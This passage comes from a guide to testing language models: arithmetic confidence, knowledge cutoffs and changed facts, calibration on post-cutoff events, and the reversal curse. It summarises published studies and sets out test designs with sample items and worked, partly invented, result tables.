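Later models probably do much better. *LLM Mental Math* (2025), an informal test updated in June 2026, asked each model seven multiplications five times. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 right, including 987,654,321 × 123,456,789, which no model had solved in May 2025. But seven items are a small sample, even with repeats, and seven out of seven gives a Wilson interval from 65% to 100%. That product, the hardest item, is also likely to appear in training data. None of the studies in this section tested GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, so a tester needs to run a pilot to find the difficult range for those models.

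More reasoning helps most with long numbers. Ni ran Gemini 3 at two settings on 44 combinations of number format and task, including arithmetic, comparison and conversion.

| Gemini 3 setting | Shorter numbers | Longer numbers | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 92.5% | 63.4% | 293 |
| High | 86.4% | 85.0% | 6,247 |

The high reasoning setting raised accuracy on longer numbers by 22 points and lowered it on shorter ones by 6. Visible replies at the minimal setting averaged 169 tokens, long enough to contain some working, so that setting did not test pure mental arithmetic. To rule out working, a tester has to ask for the number alone and check that the model complied.

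Writing out the steps helps because later digits depend on earlier partial results. According to the University of Chicago's *Why can't powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?*, small models with 2 to 12 layers correctly solved under 1% of four-digit multiplication problems after standard training. They had not learned to store and retrieve intermediate results.

Letting a model write code removes most of its calculation errors. When Liu and Ran had Qwen3.5-27B write a short program in Lean, which a computer then ran, its score on the hardest group of problems rose from 21 to 92 out of 100. A smaller Qwen model trained for the task scored 95.0% with Python, 94.6% with Lean and 38.4% with written reasoning. Almost all the programs ran, so the remaining errors came mostly from programs that calculated the wrong thing.

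In tests by Bie and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro did far better with code execution than without it, but it sometimes answered without using the tool or miscopied its result. A test with tools should record whether the model ran code, whether the expression was right, and whether the final answer matches the output.

### How confident the model should be

In arithmetic, unlike most categories, testers can estimate how likely a model is to get each item right. Bie and colleagues suggest that a model errs at each close carry independently, with probability *p*. The chance of getting a sum with *n* close carries right is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If a model gets half of its sums with 15 close carries right, *p* is about 4.5%. The table compares the resulting predictions with the confidence of an invented model that always states 90%.

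| Close carries | Expected accuracy | Stated confidence | Overconfidence gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 79% | 90% | +11 points |
| 15 | 50% | 90% | +40 points |
| 30 | 25% | 90% | +65 points |

Bie and colleagues checked the formula on sums with 15 close carries by counting how many carries a model got right before its first carry error. The formula's predictions were often close, though several models were less likely to err at the last close carry than it predicts. The formula also leaves out misalignment, so it would overestimate GPT-5's accuracy. For multiplication, the tester can use the curves of Balter and colleagues instead. In both cases, the tester should fit the estimate on one set of items and check it on another before comparing it with the model's stated confidence.

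If token probabilities are available, the tester can also check the probability of each digit. If it drops at close carries, the model has some signal of where it may go wrong, even if it states 90% confidence every time.

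## Testing knowledge of recent and changed facts

The correct answer to a question about the world can change between the time a developer collects the training data and the time a user asks, so every test item in this category needs a date as well as an answer.

### Item types and dated answer keys

A model may not know that something happened, or may know it and still give the old answer. It may also misjudge where its own knowledge ends, or accept an event that somebody made up. These errors need separate items. (Requests for recent references belong with citations.)

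| What the item tests | Sample question | Right response | Matched control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of a recent event | Who was shot dead outside a New York hotel early on 4 December 2024? | Brian Thompson | A similar event from well before the cutoff |
| Current or outdated answer | As of December 2026, how many provinces and centrally run cities does Vietnam have? | 34 (outdated answer: 63) | A fact that the same reform left unchanged |
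| Awareness of its own limits | What was US inflation in June 2023? Say whether you know or are guessing. | 3.0%, marked as known, or a guess marked as a guess | The same question without the claim |
| Resistance to invented events | Which province did Lai Châu become part of in Vietnam's 2025 reform? | None, because Lai Châu stayed as it was | The same question about Bình Dương, which joined Ho Chi Minh City |

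The Vietnamese samples draw on *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026), a set of 7,995 items about a reform that cut the number of provinces from 63 to 34 on 1 July 2025. Eleven provinces stayed as they were, so questions about them can serve as controls.

A dated answer key stores each answer with the period when it is correct, its source, and the date it was last checked. For the item on the number of Vietnamese provinces, the key lists 63 up to 30 June 2025 and 34 from the next day. The scoring program can then distinguish outdated replies from other wrong ones. The key itself also needs updating. Three provinces became centrally run cities during 2026, and changes of this kind left four items with answers that were correct only for the original date. Economic figures need extra care because agencies revise them. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scores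 each answer against the figure first published.

### Why a published cutoff is only a guide

A tester has to know where a model's training data end to choose events it cannot have learned about. Developers publish cutoff dates to warn users about unreliable answers, not to guarantee that the model knows nothing later, as *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* points out. The date may cover only the main training data, and examples of preferred answers collected afterwards can add a few later facts. Some developers publish no date. Papers can also list different dates for the same model. *Re-Search* (2026) lists June 2024 for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, while *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) lists July.

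Asking the model for its knowledge cutoff date is even less reliable. Pęzik and colleagues compared the cutoff dates given by the developer and by the model with the points at which the model's knowledge of the news dropped.

| Model | Developer's date | Model's own date | Measured drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Grok 4 | November 2024 | October 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
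| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February 2023, September 2023 |

A model's knowledge of events often declines in the months before its official cutoff. One likely reason is that people go on writing about an event for years, so the training data contain relatively little about the last few months. The release date is the only firm limit on how recent the model's knowledge can be, provided that nobody adds newer facts to the instructions that come with it.

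### Finding the month in which accuracy drops

LLMLagBench estimates the boundary of a model's knowledge from 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025, roughly seven a week. A language model drafted about 8,400 questions from news reports, and the researchers kept those that nobody could have answered before the event. For example, they rejected "On what date in 2021 did Cinco de Mayo occur?" because the festival always falls on 5 May. The model that drafted the questions also scored each answer from 0 to 2 against a reference answer, and a program looked for dates at which the scores dropped suddenly.

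Searching for a drop by hand is simple. Here are invented results for a model that answered 20 questions about each month.

| | Jan | Feb | Mar | Apr | May | Jun | Jul | Aug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, out of 20 | 16 | 14 | 17 | 15 | 13 | 5 | 3 | 4 |

For each possible break, the tester separately averages the monthly values before and after it, then adds up the squared differences between each month's value and the average for its side. The best break has the smallest total.

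| Break | Average before | Average after | Total squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.9 | – | 238.9 |
| After April | 15.5 | 6.3 | 67.8 |
| After May | 15.0 | 4.0 | 12.0 |
| After June | 13.3 | 3.5 | 93.8 |

Accuracy therefore drops in June. Extra breaks never make the fit worse, so the method adds a fixed penalty for each one. The best second break, after April, would lower the total only from 12 to 7, so a penalty of 20 would rule it out. The tester can check how stable the estimate is by repeating the search many times, each time redrawing the questions within each month at random and allowing repeats.

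Refusals can make a model's knowledge seem to end earlier than it does. LLMLagBench told models not to speculate and to write "I don't know" when unsure. After the last drop in score, refusal rates ranged from 13% for Gemma 3 4B to 99% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. If a developer has trained a model to decline questions about anything after its official cutoff, its score will drop there even if it knows later facts. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives a possible example. GPT-4o denied any record of a meeting between Biden and Xi in 2023, but when told that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. It may have guessed, since the press was already discussing the visit in October. A second run that requires a best guess for every question helps separate refusal from ignorance.

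The questions themselves can also cause a drop. Of the 35 models that Pęzik and colleagues tested, 11 models from nine developers first drop in the same two weeks of February 2023. The researchers suggest that a model with several drops went through several stages of training, but nine developers are unlikely to have ended a stage at the same time. Harder questions from that point on, or a change in the web data they all use, would explain the coincidence better. A tester who sees several models drop together should check the questions first.

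The date at which a model's knowledge ends also depends on the subject. Llama 3.3 70B's knowledge of the news extended to September 2023, but Qian and colleagues found that its accuracy on monthly financial figures fell to chance after mid-2021. The dated questions should therefore resemble the items in the suite.

Open models allow a quicker estimate. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) gave models the words "In 2022 there", varied the year, and noted when "is" or "will" became more likely than "was". The estimates were off by ten months on average across 13 models that had not yet had chat training. This method is too coarse to identify a month, but it doesn't require questions about events.

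### Models that know the change and give the old answer

Phan and Nguyen tested 67 models, including several from autumn 2026, by asking which province an old address is now in. At least 20 had information on the provincial reform, meaning that they got at least half the answers right when the question mentioned it. When the question gave no date or hint of a change, 14 of these 20 named the new province alone for at most 11% of the addresses. Starting the question with "As of" and the month was enough to get the new province from most of them, and six reached 100%.

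The position of the date matters. Operators often put today's date in the system prompt, the instructions that a model receives before the conversation. With the date there and reasoning off, 10 of 12 models still gave outdated answers 68% to 100% of the time. With reasoning on and "As of" in the question, seven of eight models gave no purely outdated answers. In smaller models, van Adrichem and colleagues found that a system prompt changed the year that a model stated in 94.6% of cases, but the year implied by its verb tenses in only 1.7%. A tester should therefore put the date in the question, and also run a version without it to see what an ordinary user would get.

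Part of the effect may come from the wording, since an address that names an abolished district could be a question about the old map. When the questions used post-reform ward names instead, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 mostly gave the new province first, but DeepSeek's model still gave the old province for 82% of the names that had also existed before the reform.

### How a calibrated model becomes overconfident

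A model can be perfectly calibrated about the world in its training data and overconfident about the world today. Suppose it states 95% confidence in its answers to three kinds of question, and 95% of each kind were right at its cutoff. If a fact changes *r* times a year on average, at random moments, the chance that it has not changed after *t* years is e^(−*rt*). With invented rates, the position a year later is:

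| Fact | Changes per year | Chance of no change | Accuracy today | Overconfidence gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A physicist's mother | 0 | 100% | 95% | 0 points |
| A head of government | 0.2 | 82% | 78% | +17 points |
| A football coach | 0.5 | 61% | 58% | +37 points |

The model has not changed, and it would still give the same name if asked ten times. To stay calibrated, it would have to multiply its original confidence by the chance that the fact still holds, and for that it needs to know today's date. This can be tested without a new answer key by asking who the coach is "as of" six months, one year and two years after the cutoff. The model's confidence should fall with each later date, but it should stay the same when the question is about the physicist's mother.

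Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, looked inside six models with up to 9 billion parameters for a warning sign of such errors. They used 3,511 questions about 1,342 facts from Wikidata, a public database that records when people held a post. The questions covered heads of government, coaches, chairs and owners. A fact counted as drifted if the holder at the model's cutoff differed from the holder in April 2026.

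The timelines also let evaluators distinguish between kinds of wrong answers. Suppose A coached a team until 2020, B until 2023 and C since then, and someone asks a model with a 2022 cutoff in 2026 who the coach is. If the model answers B, its answer was correct at the cutoff. If it answers A, its answer was already out of date by then, and if it answers D, the name is not in the timeline.

The researchers trained a probe, a weighted sum of the model's internal activations, to predict whether a fact had drifted. On facts left out of the probe's training, its AUROC was between 0.80 and 0.93. Methods based on confidence, consistency or signs of correctness averaged between 0.49 and 0.56, about the level of chance. The researchers used only questions about years after each cutoff, because otherwise the year in the question would reveal whether the fact had drifted.

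The probe can only pick up signs that a fact was likely to change, since it cannot detect an event that happened after training. A formula based only on how often the holder had changed before the cutoff scored 0.71 on the questions where it applied, better than any confidence measure. The probe scored 0.91 on the same questions, so the models seem to contain more information about likely change than the past rate alone provides.

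Confidence was near chance at showing which facts had changed, but this result does not measure how well it shows which answers were wrong. Wrong answers about unchanged facts made up between 50% and 84% of each model's results, and low confidence in those would lower its score. Elbadry and colleagues also simulated a system that can look up 20% of the questions. Choosing them at random would find about 20% of the outdated answers. Choosing those with the least certain first token found 45%, so confidence does help. Choosing by past rate of change found 49%, and choosing by the probe found 63%. Most testers cannot access the activations that the probe needs, so labelling each item with its usual rate of change is the practical alternative.

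### What models know and what they say they know

Qian and colleagues compared a model's knowledge with its claims of knowledge on 2,226 US financial facts from 1999 to 2026, including inflation figures, share prices and interest-rate decisions. In one prompt, the model had to choose among listed values. In another, each value appeared twice, once with "I know this value" and once with "I do not know this value" and the value given as a best guess.

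Their controls keep two easy strategies from raising scores. Choosing the value closest to last month's gives the right answer for 47% of the numerical facts, so the researchers left those facts out of the accuracy figures. The Federal Reserve left interest rates unchanged in 78% of months, so the researchers gave rises, cuts and no change equal weight to keep a model from scoring well by always answering "no change". Guessing then scores about 27%.

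| Model | Right | Says it knows | Right when it says it knows | Right when it says it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 95% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 65% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 83% | 34% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43% | 48% | 58% | 29% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36% | 71% | 38% | 31% |

GPT-5 is underconfident, while the small Qwen model claims to know far more than it does. The first two columns are not strictly comparable, because accuracy covers only the 1,340 facts that passed the controls and the claims cover all 2,226. The last column doesn't have this problem, and the 61% there is far above chance. Within the period it knew, GPT-5 said it did not know 46% of the facts but still got 75% of those right. For later facts, it said it did not know almost all of them and got 33% right.

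Some of these disclaimers may be fair, because recognising Intel's closing price among four options is easier than recalling it to the cent. The gap between accuracy and claimed knowledge was widest for share prices, where GPT-5 chose the correct option 59% of the time but claimed to know the answer only 5% of the time. Asking the model for the probability that its chosen option is correct would avoid the ambiguity of "know".

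Models can also output claims to know facts from periods where their accuracy is no better than chance. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy fell to chance for figures after the second quarter of 2021, but its responses still included claims to know figures up to early 2023. For GPT-5, above-chance accuracy and claims of knowledge both ended in the third quarter of 2024, in line with OpenAI's stated cutoff.

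Telling a model to answer as if it were an earlier date reduced its claims of prior knowledge but barely affected its accuracy. For GPT-5, these claims fell from 39% to 1%, while accuracy went from 76% to 75%. In the Vietnamese tests, specifying a date could lead a model to give one of two answers it had learned. But a date cannot make a model forget an outcome, so a tester cannot create questions about the future by asking the model to pretend that it is 2023.

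### Events that never happened

A test that asks questions with false premises also needs answerable questions, or a model that declines everything will pass. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested a small model that runs on the user's device. The model made up answers to 69% of 110 questions with false premises and declined only 0.7% of 150 answerable ones. Larger models also answer questions they should decline. *PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) tested 23 models on more than 60,000 invented terms and found that even the strongest often failed to decline, especially when the question assumed that the term existed.

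Those studies mostly concern invented things, but the Vietnamese items show the same weakness with events. When the question mentioned the reform or a later date, Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 were 18 to 21 points less accurate on wards in unchanged provinces, because they placed some of them in a neighbouring province. Naming the reform also raised MiniMax-M3's accuracy on the merged provinces from 0% to 43%, although the model probably lacked knowledge of it and was apparently guessing a plausible neighbour. A date alone barely helped. Naming a change in a question therefore gives away part of the answer, and only the unchanged cases show when a model is guessing.

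An invented event dated after the model's cutoff needs a different answer key. The model cannot know that the event didn't happen, so it has no more basis for firmly denying it than for accepting it, and should express low confidence. Real events from the same months are the best controls. For a model with a June 2026 cutoff, one such event is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the Lean community certified in November 2026. If the model flatly denies that anyone has proved the hypothesis, its denials of invented events should receive little credit.

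### KalshiBench: calibration on events after the cutoff

Questions about events after a model's training cutoff test whether it can judge how likely it is to be right when it cannot remember the answer. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, December 2025) introduced KalshiBench, a set of yes-or-no questions from Kalshi, an exchange where people bet on future events. Nel tested five models on 300 questions that resolved in October and November 2025.

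| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Overconfidence gap | Published ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.3% | 73.8% | +4.5 points | 0.120 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.3% | 73.7% | +9.4 points | 0.284 |
| Kimi-K2 | 67.1% | 79.4% | +12.3 points | 0.298 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.3% | 80.1% | +14.8 points | 0.395 |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.7% | 81.7% | +16.0 points | 0.297 |

Always answering "no" would have been right 60% of the time, so the models had only a small advantage. With 300 questions, each gap has a margin of error of about 5 points. Claude's gap could be due to chance, but the others are too large for that.

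The published ECE figures are less trustworthy. The prompt asked for the probability that the answer was "yes". GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times but gave a number below 50 only once, so it was evidently reporting confidence in its own answer. The scoring therefore treated a correct "no" at 95% as a 95% forecast of "yes" and recorded a large error. DeepSeek and Kimi often seem to have reported confidence in their own answers too. The gaps in the table avoid this problem because they use the strength of each forecast, whether it favours "yes" or "no".

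Nel concludes, mainly from GPT-5.2's poor ECE, that extended reasoning harms calibration. The scoring problem undermines that conclusion, and the study did not run the same model with and without extended reasoning. It is safer to ask the model for "the probability that your answer is right", and testers should run a pilot to check that low numbers are consistent with "no" answers.

Two of the models had stated cutoffs in October 2025, the month the questions began to resolve. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* recommends leaving a few months between the cutoff and the events tested, or using only events after the model's release date. It also warns that the choice of questions can reveal the outcome. If a 2025 test includes the question "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100?", written in 2021, the answer must be "no", because she would not have turned 100 until 2026 and a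 "yes" could not yet have been confirmed.

These results describe models from late 2025, and AI forecasting improved greatly in the following year. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that professional forecasters' lead over the best AI team in a regular contest fell from 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 to 0.26 points in summer 2026, too small to distinguish from chance. The Forecasting Research Institute announced in July 2026 that AI had probably matched skilled humans on the institute's own test, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). The leading systems are usually built for forecasting, and *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) puts general models about six months behind them. KalshiBench gave general models only a question and its description, so a fair test of progress would use the same method on current models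 with new questions.

### What search changes

With search on, a right answer no longer shows that the model had learned the fact.

| Condition | What a right answer requires |
|---|---|
| No tools | Having learned the fact and applying the date |
| Old and new passages supplied | Choosing the newer passage |
| Live search | Deciding to search, finding a current page and using it correctly |

Phan and Nguyen gave seven small models with no knowledge of the reform a passage written after it, and the models got 71% to 98% of the answers right. When they added an older passage from the same kind of source, 14% to 30% of the answers were outdated. Labelling each passage with its date recovered at most 4 points. Five models that already had knowledge of the reform gave outdated answers at most 5% of the time. That knowledge may have helped them choose between the passages, but most of these models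 were also larger or came from other developers.

A model may not use a tool it has access to. The researchers offered six models a tool that returns today's date, with reasoning turned off. Five never called it, and GPT-6 Luna called it for 29% of the questions but still gave the old province every time.

Limiting a search engine to past dates also doesn't reliably reproduce what a search would have found then, because pages change without a new date and today's ranking reflects later events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* shows that a search for "wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018 prominently features the city's Institute of Virology, which became widely known only with COVID-19. To test a model as of a past date, the tester should supply saved copies of pages from that time.

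When the model can search the web, the tester should record whether it searched, the date of each page it opened, and whether its answer matches the newest page. The tester should also ask the model how confident it is with and without search. If its confidence rises as much after it reads an old page as after a current one, it is not accounting for the age of its sources. The tester should recheck the answer key on the day of the run, because the search may find a change that the key does not yet include.

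## Testing whether facts can be recalled in reverse

A model can recall a fact when asked about it in one direction but fail when asked in the other. In 2023, GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named this failure in *The Reversal Curse*. A model that has learned "A is B" may not produce A when asked about B.

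### The two experiments of 2023

Berglund and colleagues trained GPT-3 on facts about invented people, so they knew the order in which each name and description had appeared in training. Some sentences put the name first ("Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'") and others put the description first. There were 30 facts of each kind, each written in 30 paraphrases that kept the order. For every fact, the researchers then used new wordings to ask for the description given the name, and for the name given the description.

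| Order in training | Asked in the same order | Asked in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50.0% is low partly because a description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name. In the reverse direction, when given a description, the model assigned the correct name no more probability than a random name. This held in all twelve training runs, across four model sizes.

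This design isolates the effect of word order, but it adds a few dozen facts to a finished model, and models learn most of what they know before that point. The researchers therefore also asked GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 celebrities. It named 79% of the parents, giving 1,573 parent-child pairs. When given the parent, it named the celebrity in only 33% of the pairs, even though it had ten attempts at each and needed just one right answer.

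The 33% covers only pairs in which GPT-4 had already named the parent, so accuracy on those pairs fell from 100% to 33%, not from 79%. OpenAI may also have trained GPT-4 not to identify private individuals. That can't fully explain the gap, because Llama models without such training were also much better at naming the parent than the child. But outsiders don't know the order in which these facts appeared in GPT-4's training data, so the celebrity experiment is weaker evidence about the cause.

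### Building a fair pair of questions

*Analysis of Inverse Relation Directionality in Large Language Models* (Efeoglu and Paschke, 2026) defines the inverse of a relation as the one that holds from *x* to *y* exactly when the original relation holds from *y* to *x*. For example, the inverse of "is the mother of" is "is a child of". A valid inverse can still have several right answers, which makes an open question unfair.

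Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing* that "Who wrote *The Trial*?" has one answer but "What did Kafka write?" has many. If the answer key lists only *The Trial*, a model that correctly answers *The Metamorphosis* is recorded as failing to reverse the fact. For relations with many correct answers in reverse, Xu and colleagues use a yes-or-no question, such as "Did Kafka write *The Trial*?" The test then also needs questions with false author-book pairs, or a model that always says yes will pass. A yes-or-no question also supplies both halves of the fact, so it no longer tests recall.

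The celebrity experiment had a mild form of the same problem. The prompt asked the model to "name a child" of the parent, but only the celebrity's name counted as correct. The model had ten attempts, to allow for siblings, but it would still have failed if it named the celebrity's sister every time. An answer key that lists every child avoids this.

A fair test can follow these steps:

1. Choose a relation with a valid inverse and one right answer in each direction, or list all the right answers.
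2. Choose facts that texts rarely state backwards. Famous facts usually appear in both orders, and Mary Lee Pfeiffer is now a poor test because so many discussions of the 2023 experiment name her son. Avoid parents and children who share a surname, which gives away half of the answer.
3. Give both questions the same format and a similar amount of detail. "Pauline Koch was the mother of which physicist?" excludes her daughter, but it also invites the guess "Einstein". Asking the same question about an invented mother shows how often the model guesses that name anyway.
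4. Confirm that the model knows the forward fact, for example by requiring four right answers in five runs. Then ask the forward question again and score only the new answer. Otherwise, lucky answers in the confirmation runs would inflate the forward score and widen the gap.
5. Ask the reverse question in a separate conversation in which the answer has not appeared.
6. Add a matched control that states the forward fact in the prompt and then asks the reverse question.

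The control places the fact in the prompt to show whether the model can interpret the question. In tests by Berglund and colleagues, GPT-3 models of every size, given three worked examples, reversed between 97% and 100% of these facts. Very small models can fail the control. *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (2025) gave small models sentences such as "The son of Michael is John" and checked which name they gave a higher probability after "The father of John is". The GPT-2 baseline tended to favor the wrong name.

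A failed control can also reveal a faulty test item. Efeoglu and Paschke gave five small models a sentence about Niels Bohr "and his son Aage" and asked for the relation "from Aage to Niels Bohr". The expected answer was "child", but "father" is at least as natural, since Niels is Aage's father. On one of the two data sets, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B scored below 3 out of 100 in both directions when the prompt did not define the relations. A score that low with three options to choose from suggests that the models read the question the other way round, or that the scoring program misread their replies. Before attributing failures to a model's memory, a tester should fix or drop any item that capable models fail even when the prompt states the fact.

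### Recalling an answer and recognising it

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, February 2026) tested 13 current-generation chat models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and found a much smaller gap between direct and reverse questions than the one in GPT-4. The answer to a direct question is the item that comes later in the source text, and the answer to a reverse question is the one that comes earlier. For example, "Where did Oasis play their first gig?" is direct, and "Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?" is reverse.

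The researchers also checked whether each model had stored the fact. They showed it the original passage, stopping just before the answer, and counted the fact as stored if the model could supply the answer. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. The table gives GPT-5's results on stored facts. The figures with reasoning are calculated from the gains the study reports.

| GPT-5 | Direct questions | Reverse questions | Gap |
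|---|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning | 82.9% | 74% | 9 points |
| With reasoning | about 95% | about 93% | 2 points |

Twelve of the 13 models did worse on reverse questions. But when the models had four options to choose from, nine did better on reverse questions and the other four did about equally well on both.

These results suggest a failure of recall more than missing knowledge. If a model had never learned that Oasis played at the Boardwalk, neither a list of options nor extra reasoning should help it much. With reasoning turned on, models built for it recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts they had failed to recall, but at most 20% of the facts they had not stored.

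Calderon and colleagues go further and conclude that the models have learned the association in both directions, but the multiple-choice results don't establish that. When "Oasis" is among the options, a model can recall where Oasis first played and match the venue to the question, which uses only the forward direction. A model that reasons before answering may do the same by proposing bands and checking each one. The test for stored facts also ran in the forward direction, so it favoured facts that the model could recall that way, which may have widened the gap on open questions.

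An earlier experiment supports this reading. In *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained six small chat models on facts about invented people, then gave them a description and asked for the name.

| Order in training | Open question | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 0.3 to 3.9 | 65% to 78% |
| Description, then name | 85 to 94 | 22% to 31% |

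The open-question scores, out of 100, measure how much of the right answer the reply contains. In the second row, the models could answer open questions but did no better than guessing on multiple choice. When Lin and colleagues asked models to write down a relevant fact before choosing, the models usually began with a name, which helps only if they have learned to go from the name to the description. Multiple choice can therefore hide a reversal failure or create a new one, so a suite should report multiple-choice and open-question results separately.

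### Word order or the meaning of the relation

A model might fail a reverse question because it doesn't understand that a father's counterpart is a son, or because it has only practised the fact in one order. A left-to-right model that reads "A is the father of B" learns to predict B after A, but gets no practice at predicting A after B. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, separated the two explanations in January 2026 by training small models from scratch on invented families. For the training sentence "A is the father of B", the possible questions are:

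| | Gives A, asks for B | Gives B, asks for A |
|---|---|---|
| Same relation | A is the father of whom? | Who is the father of B? |
| Inverse relation | Who is the son of A? | B is the son of whom? |

The models did far better on the left-hand column, which keeps the training order, and changing the relation made little difference. The gap also appeared with symmetric relations such as "friend", which have no inverse meaning to learn. Word order was therefore the main cause of the gap in these models. The gap nearly vanished for facts about jobs, which appeared in both orders during training, but these also differ in kind from family facts.

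Zhu and colleagues controlled everything the models read, which nobody can do with a commercial model. But their sentences came from templates and covered few relations. They also did not measure the forward–reverse gap in a model with ordinary pretraining, so the experiment can't show how much of GPT-5's nine-point gap comes from word order. A tester can ask a current model the same four questions, using real facts that texts nearly always state in one order.

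Other work suggests that left-to-right training only partly explains the reversal curse. Masked diffusion models learn to fill in hidden words anywhere in a text, so they practise predicting A from B. The curse is much weaker in these models, but *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes that some failures remain and lists fragmented names and uneven training data among the proposed reasons.

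Filling the gap in "___ is B" and filling the gap in "B is ___" are different tasks, so the improvement in masked diffusion models needs explaining. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (Jeon, Shin and colleagues, 2026) shows how training on one task can help with the other in a single-layer model. The model stores how strongly B indicates A regardless of position, and position affects only how much attention B receives. Larger diffusion models behave consistently with this account, but the proof doesn't cover them.

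Wang and Sun (2026), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, attribute the reversal curse to a weakness in how models bind concepts together. They built a model that overcomes the failure without training it on reversed data or letting it look ahead in the text. If a left-to-right model can avoid the failure, reading order alone doesn't make it inevitable.

### What training fixes change

Developers can repair the failure by hiding parts of a fact during training and making the model restore them. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (April 2026), Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry examined what this does inside BERT-Large, Gemma 3 4B and some small models trained from scratch. On three sets of facts, ordinary training left reverse accuracy near zero, while hiding parts of the facts raised it to between 17% and 100%. If the training never made the model predict A, the answer to the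 reversed question, reverse accuracy fell back to 0% on all three sets.

The researchers then compared the models' internal activations for a fact and its reverse. These were far apart, in some cases about as far apart as the activations for unrelated facts. Given the step from one fact to another, a simple linear classifier also could not reliably tell whether the second fact was the reverse of the first or one of certain other facts. One would expect both results if the models store "A is B" and "B is A" as separate entries.

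Editing experiments also suggest that language models store the forward and reverse versions of a fact separately. Xu and colleagues used a leading method to change facts inside Llama 3 8B. The edited model gave the new fact 98.45% of the time in the forward direction but only 0.88% of the time in reverse.

Coda-Forno and colleagues can't rule out a more complicated, nonlinear link between the two entries, and their models are far smaller than current chat models. Two entries would also serve a user as well as one, provided both exist. The finding matters more for testing, because a high reverse score on facts a model was trained on in both directions is weak evidence that it can reverse facts it was trained on in only one.

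### Recording confidence on both halves

No published study appears to compare a model's confidence when recalling the same facts forward and in reverse. The nearest evidence is from Berglund and colleagues, who found that the right name was no more probable than a random one when a fact was reversed. This result doesn't cover the probability of the name the model actually gave, so the model could still have been very confident in a wrong answer.

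To measure this, a tester can ask the forward and reverse questions of each pair in separate conversations, require a best guess, and collect a stated confidence after each answer. The tester then calculates how much the overconfidence gap changes from the forward questions to the reverse ones. The change is zero if confidence falls by as much as accuracy. The results below are invented, for 200 pairs and a model that states one confidence value for all forward questions and another for all reverse ones.

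| | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Overconfidence gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 96% | 95% | −1 point |
| Reverse | 60% | 80% | +20 points |
| Change | −36 points | −15 points | +21 points |

Confidence fell by less than half as much as accuracy. Suppose the model got both halves right in 118 pairs, only the forward half in 74, only the reverse half in 2, and neither in 6. McNemar's test on the 74 and the 2 confirms that accuracy fell. The increase in the overconfidence gap, calculated pair by pair, has a 95% interval of 14 to 28 points, so chance doesn't explain it.

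A fall in average confidence may only mean that the model has lower confidence on every obscure name, whether or not its answer is right. To check whether confidence is lower on the wrong answers, the tester should compute the AUROC on the reverse half alone. In this example it is 0.5, no better than chance. The tester should also repeat the comparison with reasoning on, since the model may then answer correctly but keep its low confidence, which would make it underconfident.

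When asked for facts about people, a model may answer "I don't know" because of a privacy rule rather than uncertainty. Pairs of bands and venues, or books and authors, are therefore safer to test than celebrities and their parents.

The tester can also check an answer by asking about the same fact in the forward direction. If a model names Max Born as Pauline Koch's son, the tester can open a new conversation and ask who Max Born's mother was. Any answer other than Pauline Koch casts doubt on the first reply. If this check catches many wrong answers that the model gave at high confidence, its stated confidence did not reflect information it had against those answers.

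## Testing citations

A reference contains several facts, and a model can get some right while inventing the rest. It can also give an accurate reference to a work unrelated to the claim. A tester should record three failures separately, because each needs a different check.

| Failure | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The work does not exist | "Adaptive watermarking for source code protection", by Alex Brown and James Wilson | Search several databases and the web |
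| The work exists, but its details are wrong | A real paper on a method named AugMix, cited under a garbled title | Compare each field with the publisher's record |
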